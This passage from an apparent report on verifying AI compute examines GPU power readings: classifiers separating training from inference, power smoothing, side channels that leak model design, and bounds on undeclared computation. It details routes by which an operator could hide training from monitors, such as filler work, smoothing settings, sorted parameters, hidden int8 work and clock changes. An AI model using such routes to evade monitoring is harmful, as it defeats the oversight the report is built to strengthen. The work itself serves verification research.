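For this reason, Cankaya makes physical security a prerequisite. Guards or cameras would watch everyone who enters the data centre and what they touch, and sensors would look for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Seals alone would not be enough. The draft assumes that the operator can communicate with the servers only through the tapped link, and aims to keep any leak below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 50 years. But the same leak could carry 125 characters of text a second, enough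 for someone to use a model secretly.

Training is harder to monitor with network taps than answering users' questions is. When accelerators answer questions, most of the heavy traffic stays within a group of a few hundred, so a tap could sit at the edge of the group. A large training run might need taps around the whole cluster, or on the much faster links between accelerators. A hidden job that used data already inside the tapped perimeter and kept its results there would leave little trace at the taps. It would still draw power, so an off-chip meter could detect activity that the taps miss.

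Cankaya's design makes little use of power measurement, and Cankaya expects totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, to be insufficient against covert AI development. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, think that power sensors and re-execution could together form a full layer of verification, though with a margin of error. They disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Power readings might help check a cap on computation, but they can't show that someone used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

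Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors and takes weeks or months to install, but lists unsolved problems with almost every component. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious about timing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would likewise put special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and run the confidential checks in a separate data centre that both sides had verified.

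## Can power readings show what kind of work a chip is doing?

A verifier has to infer the type of work from how power readings change over time, because even an accurate reading doesn't identify the program that caused it. Software can usually distinguish AI training from other work this way if nobody is disguising it. But data centres have begun smoothing out the power swings that training causes, which removes part of the pattern. Readings detailed enough to classify a program can also reveal facts about the model that the operator wants to keep secret.

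### The patterns left by training and inference

Training a large model means repeating the same step many thousands of times. Each GPU runs its share of the data through the model (the forward pass) and then calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). The GPUs then exchange their results and all apply the same update before the next step begins.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a study from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power during the calculations and close to its idle power during the exchange. In a large job on H100 servers, most of the fluctuation happened at rates between once every five seconds and three times a second. All the GPUs take each step together, so the whole cluster's power use follows the same rhythm. *Active Filter Design for Buffering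 Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports that power also jumps between peak and idle when a job starts, stops, fails or saves a copy of the model.

Inference, the use of a trained model, has no backward pass. A language model processes the user's prompt all at once and then produces its answer one token at a time. The first stage does a lot of arithmetic, while the second spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so a lightly used server draws power in bursts. A busy server's draw is probably steadier because many requests overlap.

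A regular rhythm in power readings doesn't prove that a GPU is training a model. Scientific simulations also advance in repeated steps and pause for communication, and they can draw as much power as training. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a verifier could recognise training by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt had almost exactly the same arithmetic intensity as training.

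The timing of the readings limits how much of the rhythm a verifier can see. A log with one reading a second can only capture swings that take at least two seconds. Suppose an A100, whose readings each cover 25 milliseconds, runs a training job with a 1.1-second step. Each reading would fall at a slightly different point in the step, so the log would show a slow wave repeating every 11 seconds. On an H100, the default one-second average would flatten most of the swing. A verifier could still tell that something was repeating, but might badly misjudge the length of the step.

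### Rahman and Tajdari's classifier

Rahman and Tajdari combined power with the eight other NVML readings described earlier. They ran programs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took readings once a second for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as physics simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining or leaving the GPU idle. The paper's text gives 162 distinct programs, but its table adds up to 149.

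The researchers cut each record into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. These included the average and spread of each reading, how closely a reading resembled its own value a few seconds earlier, and how fast memory use was rising. Memory growth helps identify training because a training job's memory use typically rises at the start and then levels off. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or something else.

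The researchers fitted the forest on four-fifths of the runs, tested it on the rest, and rotated until every run had been used for testing. It labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of the windows that came from training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. Logistic regression, a simpler method that weighs each feature separately and adds up the results, labelled only 89.8 per cent correctly. The researchers concluded that combinations of features carry much of the information.

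Some of these programs appeared in both the training and test data, in different runs. An early version of the classifier averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy on ordinary programs withheld from its training data one at a time. Accuracy drops when an operator disguises model training as other work. For the most difficult disguises, it is between 43 and 87 per cent if the classifier has not seen them before.

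The classifier also stayed above 99 per cent accurate when the researchers trained it without any data from one GPU model and then tested it on that model, perhaps because its training data included the same programs running on other GPUs. However, a classifier trained on a single consumer card often did worse than a coin toss on data-centre GPUs. A verifier would therefore need examples from several kinds of data-centre hardware, but not necessarily from every model it inspects.

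False alarms would again be a problem where training is rare. In the tests, more than three-fifths of the runs were training, and 97.4 per cent of the flags were correct. At the same error rates, about three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms at a site where only one GPU in a hundred was training. The verifier could wait for several flags in a row, which would remove random errors but wouldn't help if a permitted program consistently resembled training. The verifier could also raise the probability threshold for flagging a window, but the classifier would then miss more training.

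Rahman and Tajdari list other gaps in their tests. They used single servers with at most eight GPUs and trained models of no more than 70 billion parameters. The training runs that most concern regulators use thousands of servers. They also didn't test inference for many users at once, which matters for a rule that allows inference but bans training, because a permitted data centre would be serving many users. Training across many servers may be easier to recognise because the GPUs must communicate so much, but nobody has shown this with the same classifier.

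### What power adds to the other readings

At least 18 of the 166 features come from power alone, and others combine power with memory use or utilisation. Rahman and Tajdari call power a valuable feature but don't report the classifier's accuracy without it, so the experiment can't show how much of the 98 per cent depends on the power sensor.

One argument that power readings can distinguish training from inference is that training takes more computation. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a token needs about three times the energy of processing the same token in inference. An operator can't avoid this extra energy use without giving up the update to the model. A study of Microsoft's data centres also found that inference draws less power than training.

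The threefold difference is per token, however, and the nine readings don't include the number of tokens. A server that trains on one million tokens uses roughly the same energy as one that processes three million in inference. Energy could distinguish training from inference only if the verifier knew how many tokens the server had handled, perhaps from the operator's declaration.

In the four-week study mentioned earlier, Wassermann and colleagues monitored H100s on 52 servers at RWTH Aachen University and compared each GPU's average power with several measures of how busy it was.

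| Measure of use | Correlation with power |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation, from nvidia-smi | 0.79 |
| GPU utilisation, from NVML's newer GPM counters | 0.86 |
| Streaming multiprocessor (SM) utilisation | 0.95 |
| SM occupancy, the share of the multiprocessors' thread slots in use | 0.84 |

In a linear fit, ordinary GPU utilisation accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in power and SM utilisation for about 90 per cent (the squared correlations). Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings include ordinary GPU utilisation but not SM utilisation, so power probably helps their classifier by substituting for the missing SM reading. A verifier that already had SM utilisation would learn less from power.

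The readings were one-minute averages from a university cluster that runs scientific programs, and the study did not sort them into training and other work. They show that power closely follows how busy a chip is, but not that it reveals what kind of work the chip is doing.

The newer GPM counters can also overstate how busy a GPU was, because they measure SM utilisation as a share of clock cycles, and the clock slows down when the GPU is idle. If a GPU works for 60 per cent of a minute at 1,980 megahertz, with all its multiprocessors busy, and then idles at 345 megahertz, the counter reads about 90 per cent because most of the clock cycles fall in the busy part. When Wassermann and colleagues compared raw SM utilisation with a detailed profiler, the average difference was 28 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed reduced it to about 2 points. Without that correction, a verifier could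 mistake a job with long pauses for one that ran almost continuously.

### More detailed counters

NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, records what happens inside each small program that a GPU runs. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check the size of a model during inference. A customer might want to know that a cloud company is running the large model it charges for, and a regulator might want to know that a model is no larger than its operator declared.

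The method works because a model's dimensions determine the size of its matrix multiplications and how much data the GPU loads. According to the project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, the software searches for a model that breaks the declared limit but could have produced the same counts, and treats the declaration as false if it finds one. The researchers tested declarations 25 per cent above and below the true size on an H100 and two consumer cards.

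Rahman and Tajdari say Wave is 87 to 93 per cent accurate and has an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a program that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. They describe its task as telling types of inference apart, which differs slightly from the description in the repository, and they acknowledge that Wave's results aren't directly comparable with their own. The repository has instructions for measuring the overhead, but its main page doesn't give the result.

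Even if the true overhead were much lower, no operator would accept a profiler like this running all the time. But the repository's tests on minimum model size generate only two tokens, so a verifier could perhaps use the profiler for occasional spot checks. GPM is a middle option, with counters on Hopper and later GPUs that cover tensor-core use and NVLink traffic. The counters accumulate continuously, so they include short bursts of activity between samples. Rahman and Tajdari expect that such readings would improve their classifier, but they did not test this.

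### Power smoothing

An operator may have an innocent reason for a trace that doesn't look like training, because smoothing out training's power swings protects the grid. If 100,000 GPUs finish a calculation together and each draws 500 watts less, demand on the grid falls by 50 megawatts within moments and then rises again at the next step. Choukse and colleagues warn that such swings can match the natural frequencies of long transmission lines or power-station turbine shafts, causing vibrations that build up and can damage equipment. They cite a 2019 incident in Florida in which a faulty generating unit set off an oscillation on the grid, though the unit's own swing was only about 200 megawatts.

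Several methods reduce the swings, and they affect a verifier's evidence differently.

| Method | GPU's own power readings | Meter on the building's supply | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations during pauses | Flatter | Flatter | Higher |
| Minimum power level set in the GPU | Flatter | Flatter | Higher |
| Staggering work across servers | Individual swings remain | Flatter | Probably little changed |
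| Energy storage in the rack or power supply | Swings remain | Flatter | Little changed |

Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that fills the pauses in a training job with matrix multiplications. It can hold a GPU at its full rated power while slowing the job by less than 5 per cent. The extra calculations do nothing useful, but the GPU still performs them, so counters of tensor-core activity would rise along with the power.

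NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators have a built-in feature that keeps power draw at or above a minimum level for a set time after work stops. The operator chooses both the level and the duration. In one test with the minimum set at 65 per cent of rated power, the GPU stayed at that level while its program was doing nothing. A verifier looking only at power would think the chip was busy. Utilisation counters might reveal the difference, if the hardware maintains the power draw without running a program.

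A high minimum also increases energy use. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 per cent of rated power on their record from the H100 job, and total energy rose by 10.5 per cent. With the same increase, a training run that would otherwise use 1,000 megawatt-hours would use 1,105. A verifier who didn't know about the setting might attribute the extra 105 megawatt-hours to undeclared work.

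Smoothing can remove almost all of the rhythm that training produces in power readings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software on a large GB200 training cluster that can put a load of nearly 800 watts on each accelerator. With the software running, the pulses caused by training disappeared from the cluster's power record. An engineer can switch it on with a single setting, so the pattern in a power log could change suddenly without any change in the training job.

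Power smoothing is a particular problem for the version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier that they recommend for real use. This version first decides whether a program is AI, then separates training from inference. For the second step, they removed features such as average power so that the classifier relies on rhythm and the shape of changes over time. Smoothing flattens the power rhythm, although it shouldn't change how much memory a training job uses. Rahman and Tajdari do not report any tests with smoothing switched on, so we don't know how much accuracy the classifier would lose.

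Energy storage outside the GPU would be much easier for a verifier to accommodate. The active filter in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* sits in the power supply, and Choukse and colleagues favour batteries or capacitors in each rack. In both cases the GPU's sensor still records every power swing. But its readings would no longer rise and fall with those of an outside meter, so a verifier who compared their timing could mistake the smoothing for tampering. Comparing total energy over an hour or a day would avoid most of that problem.

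Staggering work across servers has a similar effect. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of power systems for AI data centres, notes that servers working at slightly different times are less likely to produce one large swing in power. A meter for the building would then show a fairly steady load, even if each GPU's power still rose and fell.

The simplest answer is to have operators declare their smoothing settings. Choukse and colleagues say a cloud company can program the GB200's settings without going through the operating system, so a verifier might be able to read them the same way. The GB200's smoothing feature also wears out with use, and NVIDIA included a counter of its remaining life that might help confirm how much smoothing an operator had done. Firefly has no such counter. Choukse and colleagues also point out that the filler could be a useful, lower-priority job instead of wasted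 calculation, which would let an operator fill the pauses with undeclared work.

### What the readings reveal about a model

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it doesn't access a model's parameters, training data or hyperparameters (design choices such as the number of layers). The power readings don't contain this information directly, but someone may be able to infer part of it from them.

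In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) did this using only power and temperature, two of the nine readings. They imagined a cloud GPU divided between several customers, one of whom wants to know what model another is running. NVIDIA's software keeps the customers' memory and computation separate, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip. Any customer could read those sensors through nvidia-smi without administrator rights.

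The researchers ran language models on an A40, a data-centre GPU, and recorded both sensors seven times a second for two minutes. They collected 100 such records per model and trained a neural network on them. Given records from eight published language models in four families, the network identified the correct family 89 per cent of the time on average. Within a family, it identified the right number of layers or attention heads (the parts of a model that relate words to one another) every time. Accuracy hardly changed when another program was running on the same GPU.

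These results are less alarming than they sound. Four of the eight models came from one family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. To find the number of attention heads in that family, the network only had to choose between four known models. None of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each run. They recovered parts of the design but not the parameters, which are usually the most valuable secret. The method might reveal only the approximate size of a new model with an unfamiliar design.

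Even partial information can be useful to a rival. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the number of layers and attention heads to build a copy of a translation model, and its output closely matched the original's. They also used similar copies of vision models to design altered images that fooled the originals about 93 per cent of the time. A record of a training run could also reveal how long each step takes and how often the job fails, which would help a competitor judge how efficient the operator's cluster is.

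An inspector's own meter, even outside the chip, could be as much of a risk to trade secrets as the operator's log. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered model designs from a GPU's magnetic emissions.

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose that GPU makers let only administrators read the sensors, and show other users little more than utilisation and memory use. This would stop one customer spying on another, but a verifier would still need the readings and could misuse them. They also suggest that operators prepare several slightly different versions of a model and choose between them at random. A verifier's classifier might still work, but re-execution would become harder because the operator would have to record which version handled each request.

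When the researchers told NVIDIA about the problem, the company said that telemetry should be off in more sensitive settings, including confidential computing. This advice is sensible for protecting customers, but it worsens the conflict between confidential computing and monitoring described earlier, because it would turn off the readings that a verifier wants signed.

The operator could also give the verifier less data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only 30 readings from each sensor to classify a 30-second window, whereas each of Chaudhuri and colleagues' records contained about 840. An operator could agree to share a few randomly chosen 30-second samples. These would still accumulate over months, and taking fewer temperature readings might not hide much because temperature changes slowly.

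A better protection would be to run the classifier inside the data centre and send out only its result. Rahman and Tajdari already call for attested monitoring software, to stop an operator from replacing it with a version that labels everything as inference. Attestation could also assure the operator that the software doesn't send out the raw readings. But the operator would probably insist on examining the classifier before installing it, and could then look for kinds of training it fails to recognise.

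## How much undeclared computation could an accurate power record leave undetected?

Because every operation uses energy, a verifier might be able to work out how much computation a chip did without knowing what kind of program it was running. Kimpson and colleagues examined this idea in a preprint released in October 2026 and updated on 18 November. They assumed that the verifier had a perfect meter outside the chip, which ruled out sensor errors and tampering. For an NVIDIA A100, they found that the undeclared operations consistent with the power record could, in the worst case, exceed the chip's entire capacity in the declared number format. Further checks could reduce this to about 6 per cent of capacity, but verifiers can't yet carry out all of them.

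### The energy cost of an operation

Kimpson and colleagues treat a chip's power as the sum of two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws for everything except computing. Engineers measure r in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit floating-point (fp16) numbers. At 1 pJ each, those operations would draw 312 watts.

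Suppose the meter reads 280 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The remaining 200 watts could come from 100 trillion operations a second at 2 pJ each, or from 200 trillion at 1 pJ. The verifier can't tell which without knowing the energy per operation, which depends on the number format, the data values, memory use and the supply voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the effects of format, data and memory use by multiplying matrices with 2,048 rows and columns on one A100. They tried every combination of five formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations whatever numbers are in the matrices, so any change in energy is a change in r. The table shows how many times more energy an operation uses at the top of each range than at the bottom.

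| What varies | Effect on the cost of an operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Memory use | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (an estimate) |

These effects multiply. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 pJ for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ, 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers chosen to maximize it.

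Number format matters most because wider numbers need more circuitry. A verifier also has to know the format the chip computed in, which may differ from the format of the result. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested software that imitates 32-bit multiplication using 16-bit arithmetic on a GB200. For larger matrices, it was about 40 per cent more power-efficient than true 32-bit multiplication, and users could switch it on with a single setting.

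Data values affect power draw because a circuit uses energy when its inputs switch between 0 and 1, and they never switch if every number is zero. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers. The GPU drew about 239 watts when each matrix's entries were identical and 398 watts when they were random, although random data slowed it by only 4 per cent. Dividing power by speed gives 12.3 and 21.4 pJ per operation, a ratio of 1.74. These figures include overhead, but the ratio is close to Kimpson and colleagues' 1.88.

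*Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) found that changing only the data could alter an A100's power by up to 38 per cent, with similar trends on a V100 and an H100. Sorting the numbers in a matrix reduced power. The neurons in a layer of a model can go in any order without affecting the result, so the paper suggests that sorting a model's parameters might save energy, though it had not yet tested this on a real model. An operator could perhaps use this method to make room for undeclared computation without changing the declared work.

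The saving might not show up in the running time either. In the main A100 tests by Gregersen and colleagues, each multiplication took the same time to within microseconds, regardless of the data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this evidence and warns that results may differ on other GPUs, matrix shapes and power levels.

Memory use had little effect in Kimpson and colleagues' tests because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation but 11.68 pJ to move one bit from its main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number would then take 187 pJ, as much as about 360 operations. A language model answering one user at a time performs only a few operations with each parameter it fetches, so fetching them would use most of the energy.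 Kimpson and colleagues expect memory use to have a much larger effect in programs like this.

The energy of each switch also rises with the square of the supply voltage, which a chip increases to run faster. Kimpson and colleagues weren't allowed to control the clock speed on the cluster they used. Their factor of 1.5 assumes that voltage can vary by about 10 per cent either way, which gives (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5. According to *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026), power rises in proportion to clock speed up to a point and more steeply beyond it.

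A verifier who could measure activity inside the chip would have a much easier task. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted the energy use of matrix programs on a B200. Assuming a fixed amount of energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9 per cent and a maximum of 25 per cent. When they also accounted for voltage and the movement of data, the average error fell to 0.69 per cent. But the second model needs counts of events inside the chip, which an off-chip meter can't supply and the operator could falsify.

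### Deriving the bound

Kimpson and colleagues try to find the largest amount of undeclared work an operator could do while the power record still looks consistent with the declared work. They assume that nobody can falsify the meter's record and that another method, such as re-execution, has confirmed that the operator did the declared work in the declared format. They also assume that the operator controls everything else.

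Over a fixed period, the chip uses

E = d × D + u × U + E₀

where D is the number of declared operations, d their average cost, U the number of undeclared operations, u their average cost, and E₀ the overhead energy. The verifier knows E from the meter and D from the declaration.

Undeclared work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only if the total is too high. It has to allow for an honest operator whose declared work was as expensive as possible and whose overhead was as high as possible. There is no alarm as long as

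E ≤ dₘₐₓ × D + (highest E₀)

A dishonest operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeps the overhead low. This leaves a gap between the energy the chip needed for the declared work and the energy the verifier has to allow. If the operator spends the whole gap on the cheapest possible undeclared operations, the number it can hide is

U = [(dₘₐₓ − dₘᵢₙ) × D + ΔE₀] ÷ uₘᵢₙ

where ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy.

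To express this as a fraction, divide by the chip's peak capacity, the number of declared-format operations it could perform if it ran at top speed for the whole period. Let h, the declared utilisation, be the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. The energy limit becomes s·h + b, where

s = (dₘₐₓ − dₘᵢₙ) ÷ uₘᵢₙ

b = ΔE₀ ÷ (uₘᵢₙ × peak capacity)

The slope s is the uncertainty in the energy used per unit of declared work, divided by the energy used per unit of the least energy-intensive undeclared work. The term b is the amount of undeclared work that could go undetected because of uncertainty about the overhead, even if the operator declared nothing.

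The undeclared work also has to fit into the chip's free time. If the declared work runs at top speed, it leaves a fraction 1 − h of the period free. The operator might use a faster number format in that time, so the limit is (1 − h)·γ, where γ is the peak rate in the undeclared format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. Since hidden work has to satisfy both limits, the hidden-compute bound is the smaller of the two:

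β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

A β of 0.5 means the record can't rule out undeclared work equal to half the chip's peak capacity. β can exceed 1 because the chip may perform undeclared operations faster than declared ones.

### The bound for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues' main example is an operator who declares fp16 work and hides 8-bit integer (int8) work. In their tests, each fp16 operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, depending on the data and memory arrangement. An A100's published peak for int8 is 624 trillion operations a second, twice its fp16 peak, so γ is 2.

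The card's overhead, measured while it sat idle in various states from a cold start to the moments after heavy work, was between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. Widening this range to allow for a 5 per cent meter error made the uncertainty 41.2 watts.

One experiment measured the energy used by undeclared work by running the same declared work in successive ten-second periods and adding different amounts of int8 work on zeros. Each extra operation raised the total energy by 0.53 pJ, and the analysis used a cautious lower estimate of 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure about 0.26 pJ higher because it would have included overhead energy that the chip uses even without the extra operations.

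With these figures,

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

As declared utilisation rises, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls.

| Declared utilisation, h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

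The worst case is where the two limits meet, at

h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ) = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 0.42

where β is 1.16. In terms of power, declared work at 42 per cent utilisation averages 131 trillion operations a second, which could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts. That difference of 143 watts, plus the 41 from the overhead, gives the operator 184 watts to spend. At 0.51 pJ each, 184 watts pays for 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the fp16 peak.

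In a test on another A100, the meter classified a run as honest even though it contained undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the card's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The upper figure depends on the published peak speeds. The fastest programs that Kimpson and colleagues ran reached 247 trillion fp16 and 308 trillion int8 operations a second, so int8 was only about 1.25 times as fast. At those speeds, β would be 0.91. An operator with better software could come closer to the published peaks, so a verifier shouldn't rely on this lower figure.

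Ordinary training at about 40 per cent of peak, a common level, leaves little time for undeclared work, even though that level matches the worst case. The chip is occupied nearly all the time, partly because its circuits wait for data. To reach the worst case, the operator would have to do the declared work at close to peak speed and leave more than half the period free. A record of when the declared work started and stopped could therefore help the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues leave combining energy and time measurements for future research.

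### How further checks reduce the bound

The figure of 1.16 applies if the verifier has already checked the declared format. Kimpson and colleagues then add other checks and restrictions cumulatively.

| What the verifier adds | Condition | β |
|---|---|---|
| Declared format checked | Declared work really ran as fp16 | 1.16 |
| Declared work re-executed | Clock and memory use observed, and cost transfers to the operator's hardware within 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
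| Undeclared work limited to realistic AI computation | It costs at least 2.53 pJ per operation | 0.071 |
| Overhead limited to that of a working card | The card is in use throughout, with its data in memory | 0.059 |

Re-execution measures how much energy the declared work uses with its real data, so the operator can no longer run low-energy work while the verifier allows for high-energy work. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ slightly from the operator's. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the energy figures agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent. They assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ, which reduces s from 2.14 to 0.10 and β to 0.34.

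If the verifier used a different make of chip, the gap might be 0.2 pJ, and β would be about 0.54. Different software on the same chip could also widen the gap. Liu and colleagues wrote a matrix-multiplication program for the B200 that used 5.6 per cent less energy than the best version in NVIDIA's library and ran 5.2 per cent faster. If an operator declared NVIDIA's version but used the more efficient one, re-execution would overestimate the energy the declared work needed. The verifier would therefore have to rerun the exact program the operator used.

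#### The unobserved clock

Re-execution helps little if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed of the operator's chip. Suppose some declared work costs 1.5 pJ per operation at the lowest voltage and 2.25 pJ at the highest. The verifier might rerun it at the higher voltage when the operator had used the lower one, so the uncertainty would be 0.75 pJ instead of 0.05 pJ, which gives an s of 1.47 and a β of about 1.0. Kimpson and colleagues also conclude that re-execution leaves β near 1 if the verifier can't observe the clock.

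A verifier who knew the clock speed could work out the voltage, because each chip model has a fixed relationship between the two. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to learn the clock speed: the chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could lock the clocks by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could detect the radiation that circuits give off at their switching frequency. They consider none of these ready for use. The reduction to 0.34, and the lower figures that depend on it, are therefore what a future verifier might achieve.

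#### Restrictions on the undeclared work

The largest remaining reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator wants to hide useful computation. The figure of 0.51 pJ per operation is for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a published language model, converted its main multiplications to int8 and ran it on real text. In the less energy-intensive of the two versions they tested, each operation added at least 2.53 pJ. At that rate, the same energy allows only a fifth as many hidden operations.

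An operator with efficient software could perhaps do useful work with less than 2.53 pJ, since that figure isn't a physical minimum. In the earlier tests, fp16 matrix multiplication used at most 2.19 pJ, less than the int8 layer, probably because the layer also included fp16 steps and conversions between formats. If useful work took 1.5 pJ, β would be about 0.12 instead of 0.071. That is still well below 0.34, so excluding useless work helps even if the 2.53 pJ figure is wrong.

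The final restriction limits the overhead by excluding the low idle power of a card that has just started up, since a card that has been working throughout the period can't have it. This reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and β to 0.059. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. If a trusted sensor on site could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.03.

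#### Undeclared work in fp16

A verifier might instead assume that anyone secretly training an advanced model would use fp16 or a similar 16-bit format. Undeclared operations would then use at least 0.76 pJ each, and γ would be 1 because they would run no faster than declared ones. This reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. Kimpson and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they don't think int8 training could produce the capabilities such an operator would want.

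Recent work on 8-bit training makes that less certain. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) trained language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 100 billion and 200 billion tokens. An 8-bit integer format that gives small groups of numbers a shared scale produced almost the same results as a 16-bit format. These models are far smaller than the most capable ones, and an A100 has no built-in support for the shared scales, so the result doesn't show that an operator could secretly train an advanced model this way on A100s.

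Large developers already train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and Nemotron-H as examples. The A100 can't process this format faster than 16-bit numbers, but the H100 and later chips can process it about twice as fast. For those chips, a verifier could not safely assume that γ is 1 when the declared work is in a 16-bit format.

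### The bound at the scale of a data centre

Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole facility. The figures below use simple arithmetic to illustrate the scale. They assume that each A100 has its own meter and that the bound for one card applies separately to each.

Ten thousand A100s running at their fp16 peak for 30 days would perform

10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 2,592,000 seconds = 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations

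If undeclared work is limited to fp16, the power record could leave the following amounts undetected:

| Checks on the declared work | β | Undeclared operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.66 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | About eight weeks |
| Format and re-execution, with the clock observed | 0.23 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Just over five months |

The last column uses the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. When only the format is checked, declared work uses 34 per cent of capacity in the worst case, so the operator could hide almost twice as much work as it declared.

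Even with every restriction in place, β is 0.059. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the undetected computation could therefore equal the full capacity of 5,900 chips. Baker and colleagues want to detect thousands of chips working for months, so an accurate power record might not be enough for a cluster of that size.

A facility might also have fewer meters than chips. With one meter per server, the server's other components would add to the overhead. If they left another 25 watts per GPU unexplained, the formula would give a β of 0.49 with re-execution, instead of 0.34. The operator could also choose how to spread declared work among the chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out how much this would help the operator.

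### How far to trust the figures

The formula applies to other chips, but the numbers come from one GPU model in one cluster. The range of energy use across computations could be wider or narrower on newer chips. Their additional number formats would probably increase γ, while better control of idle power would reduce b. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities together on an H100 or B200, which matter more for advanced AI than the A100.

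The reported bound is probably too low because Kimpson and colleagues did not control the A100's clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz throughout their main energy measurements. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that an A100 used the least energy to process prompts at about 1,000 megahertz. An operator who could slow the clock might therefore do both declared and undeclared work with less energy than Kimpson and colleagues measured. But a slower clock would also reduce the number of operations that fit into the period, so it wouldn't help an operator who was already short of time.

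Kimpson and colleagues read energy use from the A100's own counter, although the formula assumes an outside meter. They ran each energy measurement for about 1.5 seconds because the counter might share the gaps that Yang and colleagues found in the power sensor.

A constant percentage error in the counter would not change β, because s and b are both ratios. If the counter read 5 per cent low at every power level, the power figures for computation and the overhead range would all be 5 per cent too low. Errors that varied with the type of work would not cancel. Any uncertainty in a verifier's own meter would increase the overhead term.

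The gap of 0.05 pJ used for re-execution is an assumption based on cards of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues didn't measure how much energy use would differ with other firmware, cooling or types of chip. A verifier would have to measure the gap on its own hardware before relying on the figure of 0.34 or any lower one.

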